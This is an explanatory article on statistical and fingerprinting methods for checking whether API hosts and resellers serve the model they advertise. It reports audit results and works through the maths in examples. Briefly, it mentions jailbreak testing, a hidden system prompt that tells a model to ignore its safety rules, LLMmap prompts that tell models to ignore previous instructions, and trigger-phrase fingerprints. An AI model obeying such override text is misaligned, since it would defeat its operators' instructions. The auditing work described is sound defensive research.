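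FlashProve remains a prototype, and Anthropic tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude. Customers who want technical proof today can get attested access to some downloadable models from smaller providers. Customers of the main closed models have to rely on what they can learn from the models' answers.

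## Testing an endpoint against a trusted copy of the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and, without the host's help, compare its answers with those of a company that hosts the same model. However, the obvious ways to compare the answers don't work.

### Simple checks that fail

The easiest check is to ask the model its name, but a host can put any name in the system prompt, and some models give a wrong name even when the prompt doesn't supply one. Even a correct answer wouldn't reveal quantisation, because a quantised copy gives the same name as the original. Cai and colleagues examined this check and three others, and none reliably detected a quantised copy.

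In one experiment, researchers trained a *text classifier*, a program that learns to distinguish two models using samples of their writing. It was right about 98% of the time with two different models, but only about 50% of the time with an original and its quantised copy, which is no better than chance.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to check whether an endpoint matches the trusted copy. Quantisation often changes a score by less than the benchmark's ordinary noise, and a host that recognises well-known test questions can send them to the genuine model.

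An honest host would fail an exact-match check along with a dishonest one, because small rounding differences are enough to make its answers differ from a local copy's, even at temperature zero. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries and found no exact match between the commercial services and their local runs.

### The model equality test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing whole distributions of answers. If a host serves the named model, one of its answers should resemble a reference answer about as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The test has four steps:

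1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to the endpoint and about ten times to the reference model, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

The checker can use prompts from their own work. Most benchmarks ask for short answers at temperature zero, so they test only the model's most probable words, whereas many users want long answers at higher temperatures.

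To measure similarity, the test needs a *kernel*, a function that takes two answers and returns a number. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers $y$ and $y'$ have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the expression in the sum is 1 if the tokens at position $i$ match and 0 if they don't. This is the *Hamming kernel*, named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. Answers to different prompts always score zero.

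The test then estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. With $N$ answers from the reference model in a set $D_P$ and $N$ from the endpoint in a set $D_Q$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{y\neq y'\in D_P}k(y,y')+\sum_{y\neq y'\in D_Q}k(y,y')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{y\in D_P}\sum_{y'\in D_Q}k(y,y')$$

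where the first two sums run over pairs of separate answers, even if their words are identical. The bracketed part gives the average similarity within each set, and the last part subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets came from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.

#### An example with six answers

Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow will be", and each side gives three answers of three words, with one token per word:

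- Reference model: "cold and wet", "cold and wet", "cold and dry"
- Endpoint: "warm and dry", "warm and dry", "warm but dry"

The two identical reference answers match in three positions, and each matches the third answer in two. The average similarity within the reference set is therefore (3 + 2 + 2) / 3, or 7/3. The endpoint's answers also average 7/3.

There are nine pairs between the sets. Each "cold and wet" scores 1, 1 and 0 against the endpoint's three answers, and "cold and dry" scores 2, 2 and 1. The total is 9 and the average is 1, so

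$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{7}{3}+\frac{7}{3}-2\times 1=\frac{8}{3}\approx 2.67$$

To find the p-value, the checker pools the six answers and divides them into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The real division gives 2.67, three others give 0.44 and six give −0.67. Only the real division gives a value of at least 2.67, so the p-value is 1/10, or 0.1.

With three answers on each side, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however different the answers are. With four on each side, there are 35 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. A real test has too many divisions to try them all, so the checker shuffles the answers at random. If running the reference model takes little compute, the checker can instead draw many pairs of sets from it and measure how much the two sets in each pair differ, which may give the test slightly more power.

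#### Why count matching positions?

The Hamming kernel compares two answers token by token, so every pair provides some information. A kernel that scored 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others could in principle detect any difference between two models, but two 50-token answers are rarely identical, so a few hundred samples might contain no matches.

The drawback is that the kernel misses differences in how tokens are combined, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model outputs "cold and wet" half the time and "warm and dry" the other half, while another outputs "cold and dry" and "warm and wet" equally often. At each position, the two models produce each word with the same frequency, so the true MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same forecast.

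### What the test can detect

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They compared five models at 32-bit precision with quantised copies and with *watermarked* copies, in which the software slightly biases the choice of words so that the provider can later recognise the text. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It could also detect *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small dataset, more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

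Most APIs return text and not separate tokens, and different models split text into tokens differently. For live services, the test therefore has to compare answers character by character, which is harder. This table gives its power when the reference model was Llama-3.1 8B:

| What the endpoint really served | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 1.00 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.07 |
| Watermarked copy | 0.32 |
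| Llama-3 8B, the previous version | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, the larger model in the family | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B | 1.00 |

The threshold was 0.05, so a power of 0.07 means that the test could hardly detect the 8-bit copy at all.

More samples can help. For Llama-3 8B, going from 10 to 50 samples per prompt raised the test's power to detect an 8-bit copy from 0.30 to 0.96. Prompt choice also matters. An easier version of the test, which compared tokens, detected an 8-bit copy 11% of the time with English Wikipedia prompts and every time with French and Spanish ones.

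*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalysed the answers that Gao and colleagues had published, using a classifier based on short runs of characters. On Llama-3 70B, the classifier separated the 8-bit copy from the original with an AUC of 0.99 and the 4-bit copy with an AUC of 1.00. On the 8B model, the AUCs were 0.45 and 0.53, close to chance. Text classifiers can therefore detect some quantised copies, despite the poor result that Cai and colleagues got. A checker who has the weights can test a method beforehand by quantising their own copy and measuring how often the method detects it.

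### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They used Wikipedia prompts for every model, and added programming problems and general instructions for the two smaller ones. They set the threshold at 0.01, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats rejected it. No audit cost more than $1. The Wikipedia prompts cost 14 cents at the most expensive endpoint.

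Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and Amazon had the next most failures. Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Some failures were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also varied less than they should have. When asked to continue a reference to a book about horror films, it gave the same publisher and year in all three answers that the paper prints. A lower temperature than the researchers had requested could cause this, and the test detects wrong temperatures easily, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model.

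A pass was weaker evidence than it might seem, because Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed using quantisation, which can alter a model's answers. Only one other company had disclosed changes that could do this.

The results describe services as they were in July and August 2024, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study. The results shouldn't guide anyone's choice of provider now, but the method is still useful, and most later tests build on it.

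### The rank-based uniformity test

The model equality test sends each prompt about ten times, which a suspicious host could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that sends each prompt only once. The prompts can be ordinary ones, such as those the researchers took from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

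For each prompt, the checker gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy then scores all 101. At each position in an answer, it ranks every possible next token from most to least probable, and the checker takes the natural logarithm of the rank of the token that appears there. The average of these logarithms is the answer's score. If a three-token answer used the top-ranked token twice and the third-ranked token once, its score would be (0 + 0 + 1.10) / 3, or about 0.37. A high score means that the answer's tokens were, on average, far down the local copy's rankings.

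The checker then computes the share $r$ of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the endpoint serves a worse copy that often picks unlikely words, the values of $r$ will tend to bunch near 1.

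The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures how unevenly the values are spread. With $n$ prompts, and the values sorted from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(n)}$,

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The fraction inside the brackets is where the $i$-th value would be if the values were evenly spaced. For four prompts, these positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these positions and give a statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is large enough to reject the endpoint at a threshold of 0.05.

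#### Does it do better?

Zhu and colleagues allowed their test and the MMD test 100 requests each to the endpoint. They scored each test by its average statistical power as the share of requests going to a substitute model rose from none to all, so a perfect test would score close to 1.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
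| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test was clearly better than the MMD test on 4-bit Gemma, slightly better on the other 4-bit copies, and no better on 8-bit copies, which both tests usually failed to detect. On programming prompts, the MMD test did better on both Gemma's 4-bit copy and Llama's 8-bit copy. The paper's claim that the rank-based test is "consistently" more powerful is therefore slightly overstated.

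Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90, and the MMD test scored 0.75 to 0.82.

The tests sent the same number of requests to the endpoint, but the rank-based test also used 10,000 answers from the local copy, far more than the MMD test did. The extra data doesn't fully explain its advantage, because a third test that used the same scores in a simpler way did worse than both on almost every quantised copy. But the rank-based test may not be cheaper for someone who has to rent hardware to run the reference model.

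### When the model is too large to run

These experiments used mostly small models. The most capable downloadable models are so large that few customers can run a reference copy. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest recommended setup for the 8-bit weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model is 16 data-centre graphics chips. Newer methods therefore often use the developer's own API as the reference, which means the checker has to trust the developer to serve its model correctly.

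In August 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent used this approach to test six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's API returns log probabilities and lets a user supply the beginning of an answer, so the researchers could get the next-token probabilities in 12 fixed contexts. They then sent the same contexts to each host repeatedly, 600 requests in all, and counted the tokens that came back, so the hosts didn't need to return log probabilities.

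To compare the counts with the probabilities, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the reference model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the host's. It is zero if the two match. If the reference model says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the host says "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the divergence is about 0.10. The researchers also subtracted the divergence that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size.

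All six hosts failed, even after a correction for multiple tests. Their average divergence ranged from 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Alibaba's cloud service. DeepSeek's own endpoint, which the researchers tested as a control, scored −0.0007 and passed. DeepInfra's endpoint was the only one labelled 8-bit, so lower precision alone probably doesn't explain the larger divergences at the other five.

This is good evidence that customers of the six hosts got different probabilities than DeepSeek's direct customers did, at least in those 12 contexts on those days. It is weak evidence of cheating, because when every outside host differs from the developer, the cause could be the developer's own service, such as the way it formats a prompt. Tencent also competes with some of the companies it tested in selling cloud services, although it has published the code so that others can repeat the audit.

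An average can also hide occasional bad answers. In a second test, Wu and colleagues collected 20 passages of 500 tokens from each host and measured how far each passage deviated from the reference model's predictions. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of all seven endpoints, including DeepSeek's own, but its worst passage deviated more than the worst passage from any other endpoint except DigitalOcean's. Twenty passages are too few to estimate how often such large deviations occur.

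*Token Arena* (2026), a continuous benchmark of hosted models, turns a similar comparison into a score out of 100, so customers can see how large a difference is. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to each endpoint and compares the token probabilities with those from the developer's API. It labels an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95. If the developer offers no API, it uses the best full-precision host as the reference and marks the result as less certain.

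### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Some developers now publish tests for the companies that host their models. In 2025, Moonshot released the K2 Vendor Verifier, which focuses on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model writes to have software run a search, open a file or do another task. A tool call in the wrong format usually fails, and an AI agent may need to make hundreds of calls to finish a job.

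The test described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a fixed set of prompts to a host, then checks whether the host's copy of the model calls tools when the official one does and whether the calls are in the right format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 15, 2025. Moonshot's main endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and its other endpoint made 1,984, all of them valid. The host Fireworks's calls were also all valid, but it made only 1,703, about 13% fewer than Moonshot's main endpoint, a difference that checking the format alone would have missed.

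Moonshot later released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores from other hosts, and that wrong settings, such as the temperature, caused a significant portion of the cases. Moonshot then compared many hosts with its own API and found widespread differences.

The new verifier starts by checking settings. Kimi's thinking mode should always run at a temperature of 1.0, so a correct host should reject a request for any other value. A host that accepts the request may be producing worse answers without anyone noticing, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. The verifier then runs five benchmarks, each meant to expose a particular kind of fault:

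- OCRBench, a five-minute check that the model can read text in images
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the host prepares images for the model
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems with very long answers, which can reveal quantisation and memory faults that short answers hide
- The tool-call test from the earlier verifier
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, which Moonshot runs itself and has not released as part of the package

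Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, including 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. The full evaluation took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Passing these benchmarks doesn't establish that a host's model is identical to Moonshot's, because a host can pass with a different distribution of answers. But the benchmarks do test things that a statistical comparison of short texts doesn't cover, such as images and tool calls. Most of the tests are public, which lets hosts find and fix faults but would also let a dishonest host prepare for the tests. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits when its competitors look unreliable. Customers can rely less on Moonshot's word by running the public tests themselves.

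The methods differ in what they require. This comparison comes mainly from Wu and colleagues, who caution that the counts don't represent equal power:

| Method | Requests to the endpoint | What the reference must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | 200–250 per test, with ten tests for a verdict | An equal number of answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 10,000 answers and their token ranks, from a local copy |
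| Ventor-QTest, average divergence | 600, for one token each | Probabilities for 12 contexts |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | 4,000 | Moonshot's published answers and scores |

### What a rejection means

A rejection is evidence that the endpoint's answers came from a different distribution, but it doesn't show why, and honest hosts can fail. Cai and colleagues found that legitimate differences between implementations of the same model could cause it to fail the MMD test. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of graphics chip, with a threshold that should have given 5% false alarms. The MMD test rejected the second chip in 8% to 14% of trials, and the rank-based test in 6% to 9%.

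A trivial formatting difference can greatly change a test's result. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosted service, the MMD test rejected the service in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so the MMD test's Hamming kernel found few matches. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

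Serving software can make a bigger difference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to use vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, to reproduce Moonshot's tool-call results for the first Kimi K2. Moonshot's main endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a format error. The engineer had no reason to cut corners, but the first attempt gave very different results.

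A checker can rule out some innocent causes of differing outputs by matching the host's setup before the test. One such cause is a difference in the *chat template*, the text that the serving software wraps around the user's words. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date. In 2024, Gao and colleagues could tell from the token counts hosts reported for each prompt that the hosts were leaving the date out, so they left it out of their local copy too.

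They handled precision with two references. Meta's weights are in common use at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and a host that uses either can reasonably claim to serve the published model. The researchers compared each endpoint with a copy at each precision, which gave two p-values, $p_{32}$ and $p_{16}$. They rejected the endpoint only if

$$p_{32}<\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad p_{16}<\alpha$$

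where $\alpha$ is the threshold. If the host really uses 16-bit weights, $p_{16}$ will fall below the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. Both p-values can't fall below it more often than that, so the rate of false alarms stays under control. The price is lower power, because a dishonest host now has to look different from both copies before the test rejects it.

The same rule works with more references. If a host openly serves an 8-bit copy, the checker can add an 8-bit reference and reject the endpoint only if it differs from all three. *Token Arena* similarly does not penalise hosts that disclose quantisation in the product name. But 8-bit formats differ, so the checker needs to know which one the host uses. No checker can build a reference for every combination of chip, software version and template, so a host that wants a fair test has to disclose enough about its setup for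 someone else to reproduce it.

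## Identifying a closed model by its answers

Outsiders can't run their own copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so someone who buys access through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers only with those from the developer's endpoint. Some buyers can't easily reach that endpoint. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer its API directly in China, Russia or Iran, which is one reason people there use resellers.

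### An audit of three resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) audits "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models through their own accounts, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. OpenRouter isn't one, because it discloses its routing. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was written.

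Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H. They bought access to the same eight models at each, making 24 endpoints, and sent the same prompts to these and to the developers' own endpoints.

The resellers' answers were often less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of a set of medical exam questions right at Google's endpoint but only about 37% at the three resellers. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below Google's. Reseller E did much better on mathematics and science, averaging 2.6 points below the developers' endpoints.

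To compare safety, the researchers used *jailbreaks*, which disguise a forbidden request so that the model will answer it, and scored how harmful the answers were. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 at Google's endpoint and about 0.67 at the resellers. A safety researcher who relied on a reseller would therefore have underestimated the risk from Google's model.

To check identity, they used LLMmap, a tool that compares an endpoint's answers to eight prompts with those of known models. This table shows which model each endpoint most resembled:

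| Model requested | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5 mini | Same, but a poor match | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same, but a poor match | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same, but a poor match | Gemma 2 9B |
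| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model. Some of these mismatches make little sense as fraud. Reseller H would have lost money by serving GPT-5 to people who had paid for GPT-5 mini, so LLMmap may have confused two closely related models.

The GPT-5 results are also odd, because the two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. A model that small would be very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics. More likely, the endpoints were running something else, and GLM-4-9B was just the nearest match on LLMmap's list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the named model on standard tests. They show that this is possible for weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B came within 2 points of GPT-4o mini on a set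 of science questions, although it did much worse on AIME.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers but scored 47 points lower on the medical questions. The researchers guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money. If so, an identity check alone would have missed the change that mattered most to users.

The team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly ran a different model. LLMmap gave the right verdict 96% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of the checks on the other three. The model equality test had slightly more false alarms and missed 19% of the substitutions. These figures support the audit's overall finding that many endpoints didn't run the advertised model. But all three substitutes were models that LLMmap had already identified in the audit, so the figures don't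 show how well it handles unfamiliar models.

### Implanted marks and natural patterns

A model's owner can implant one kind of *fingerprint* before release, for example by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. If the owner later suspects that a service is running the model, they can send it the phrase and check for the reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a method of this kind whose fingerprints survived quantisation and, in most of the models tested, further training.

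Implanted marks help owners catch people who copy their models, but they are of little use to buyers, who don't know the secret phrase. A mark that survives quantisation also can't reveal that a reseller is serving a quantised copy.

A buyer therefore has to rely on unintended patterns in a model's answers, such as its usual phrasing, its typical mistakes or the numbers it picks most often.

### LLMmap's eight prompts

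Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, started with about 50 prompts and added them to the test one at a time, choosing whichever improved accuracy most. They stopped at eight:

1. Who created you?
2. How do you build a bomb?
3. How big is your training dataset?
4. True or false: climate change is a pressing global issue?
5. What is your data cutoff date?
6. Which language model are you?
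7. A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish
8. Is 9/11 real?

The first, sixth and eighth prompts also tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, which makes a reseller's system prompt less likely to affect the answer. Even false answers can help tell models apart. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini wrongly calls itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi. Models also word their refusals differently.

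LLMmap turns each of eight prompts and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style. A small neural network then combines the lists and picks the most likely model. Its training data contained answers from 42 models, each run under 75 combinations of system prompt, temperature and other settings. In tests with system prompts and settings that weren't in the training data, LLMmap named the right model 95% of the time with all eight prompts and about 90% with only three.

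This version can only choose from its 42 models, so it misidentifies any endpoint running a different one. In a second version, the network produces a signature for each model, and users can add signatures for new models without retraining it. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81% for models added later. A separate check for models with no signature on file was right about 82% of the time.

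LLMmap tolerates different settings, which helps a buyer whose reseller has added a system prompt but makes the tool poor at noticing small changes. Chauvin and colleagues point out that some fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore small changes in a model. LLMmap can distinguish versions it has learned separately, such as three releases of Mistral 7B, but it has no entry for an unannounced update. If the updated model still answers the eight prompts similarly, LLMmap will continue to identify it as the old version.

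Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with Smaug, a version of Llama 3 70B that another company had trained further.

### Models derived from other models

Sometimes a buyer wants to know where a model came from. A company might claim to have built a model from scratch when it has only fine-tuned someone else's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, NeurIPS, 2025) describes a test for this.

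The test relies on fine-tuning leaving much of a model's behaviour unchanged. The checker sends the same $T$ random pieces of text to the suspected parent $f$ and the suspected child $g$, and records the next token that each model considers most likely. Their similarity is the share of prompts on which they agree:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\}$$

A similarity of 40% means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. The checker therefore measures how often the suspected child agrees with several *control models* that are known not to be its parent. The checker concludes that the child was derived from the suspected parent only if, after correcting for multiple comparisons, the two agree significantly more often than the child does with any control.

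Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With more prompts, the test found more derivations but also made more false reports, because it picked up similarities between models that were trained on similar data but not derived from one another.

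The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the derivations reported on the more varied of the two collections were real. If a checker compares two medical models using only general-purpose models as controls, the two may look related just because both specialise in medicine.

All the models in the study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how well the test would work on the much larger models that most people pay for. A company can also hide a copied model's origin by training it heavily enough.

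### One-word answers

Models are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly answers 42, 37 or 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favours 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these biases as fingerprints. Bruckner gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a colour, a city or a favourite number, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Collecting about 326,000 answers through OpenRouter cost $34.44.

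To compare two models on one task, Bruckner used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of answers, $M$ is their average and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this value is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The distance between two models is the average of this value over all tasks and languages.

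When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves, the typical distance between the halves was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between different models. The test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. With only eight combinations of task and language, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%.

These fingerprints can also reveal a model's origin. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were as close to those of Qwen3-235B as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. This is strong evidence of a close relationship, though not of wrongdoing, since anyone can download Qwen3-235B and build on it. Fingerprints can also miss a model's origin. An Nvidia model that is openly based on Llama 3.3 looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model, probably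 because Nvidia did so much further training.

The method is less reliable when the reference comes from a different provider. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of endpoints serving the same named model at two providers. The typical distance was 0.23, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models was much higher than this cutoff, so Bruckner overstates the result when he describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. One of the ten was GPT-4 at OpenAI and at Microsoft Azure, with a distance of 0.39. Microsoft is an official seller of OpenAI's models, so a large distance should not be treated as proof of fraud.

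Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning can change which word they choose, so his results may not apply to some of the most capable models. He also argues that checkers can reword the prompts so that sellers won't recognise them, but he hasn't tested whether rewording changes the fingerprint.

### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Bruckner's test produces a distance, not a p-value. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, introduced *distributional fingerprint auditing*, which uses similar questions but gives one p-value for each audit:

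1. Choose five prompts that ask the model to pick from a fixed set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. The researchers used two in Chinese and three in English.
2. Send each prompt 1,000 times to the developer's endpoint and count the answers. Invalid answers get a category of their own. This is the reference fingerprint, which the checker can store and reuse.
3. Send each prompt 50 times to the reseller, making 250 requests, and count the answers in the same way.
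4. For each prompt, test whether the two sets of counts could have come from the same distribution.
5. Combine the five p-values into one, and reject the endpoint if the result is 0.05 or less.

The fourth step uses Pearson's *chi-squared test*. For each endpoint and each possible answer, the checker compares the observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that would be expected if both endpoints had the same distribution:

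$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The fifth step uses the *Cauchy combination test*. With $J$ prompts and p-values $p_1,\ldots,p_J$,

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent turns a p-value of 0.5 into zero and a very small p-value into a large positive number. One prompt with strong evidence can therefore determine the result even if the others provide none. This is useful because two models may give the same answer when asked for a favourite colour but different answers when asked for a favourite number. The approximation also remains fairly accurate when the p-values aren't independent, which can happen if the requests all reach the same server.

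#### An example with one revealing prompt

Suppose one prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the checker has only 50 answers from each endpoint and counts just "7" and "anything else":

| | "7" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's endpoint | 30 | 20 |
| Reseller | 15 | 35 |

Together the endpoints chose "7" 45 times in 100. If they had the same distribution, each would be expected to choose it 22.5 times and something else 27.5 times. Every observed count is 7.5 away from its expected count, so

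$$\chi^2=2\times\frac{7.5^2}{22.5}+2\times\frac{7.5^2}{27.5}\approx 9.1$$

With two categories, this gives a p-value of about 0.0026.

Suppose the other four prompts have p-values of 0.5. They each contribute zero to the sum, while the number prompt contributes about 124. Dividing by five gives $T\approx 24.8$, and the overall p-value is about 0.013, so the checker would reject the endpoint at the 0.05 threshold. A simple average of the five p-values would have been about 0.4 and hidden the difference.

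In a real audit the reference has 1,000 answers, so the checker can estimate the developer's distribution more precisely. If the developer's endpoint returned "7" 600 times in 1,000 and the reseller's returned it 15 times in 50, chi-squared would be about 17.7.

In the combination formula, a p-value very close to 1 becomes a large negative number, so a prompt on which the two endpoints happen to agree unusually well can cancel strong evidence from another prompt that they differ.

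#### Results and cost

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families. They paired each named model with each of the other 15 as its secret substitute, and audited each of the 240 pairs 1,000 times. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. The test also distinguished models from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

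The researchers worked out costs and success rates for four of the models. With 250 requests, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct for each. With 50 requests, the figure fell to 91.5% for GLM-5.3.

| Named model | Cost of one audit | Cost of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.014 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.035 | $0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.048 | $0.96 |

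At these prices, a buyer could test a reseller every day for a year for less than $20. Buyers who can't reach the developer's endpoint could use a reference someone else collected, if they trust that person and the model hasn't changed since. In all 240 substitutions, the replacement was a different model, so the results don't show whether the test can detect a quantised copy of the original.

#### Naming the substitute and estimating its share

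A reseller might practise *partial substitution*, serving the named model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If a share $\lambda$ of requests goes to substitute $s$, the reseller's answers should be a mixture of the two models' answers. The checker looks for the substitute and share that best explain the observed counts, by maximising

$$\ell(s,\lambda)=\sum_j\sum_z n_j(z)\,\log\left[(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{0,j}(z)+\lambda\,\theta_{s,j}(z)\right]$$

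Here $n_j(z)$ is the number of times the reseller gave answer $z$ to prompt $j$, and $\theta_{0,j}(z)$ and $\theta_{s,j}(z)$ are the probabilities of that answer from the named model and the substitute.

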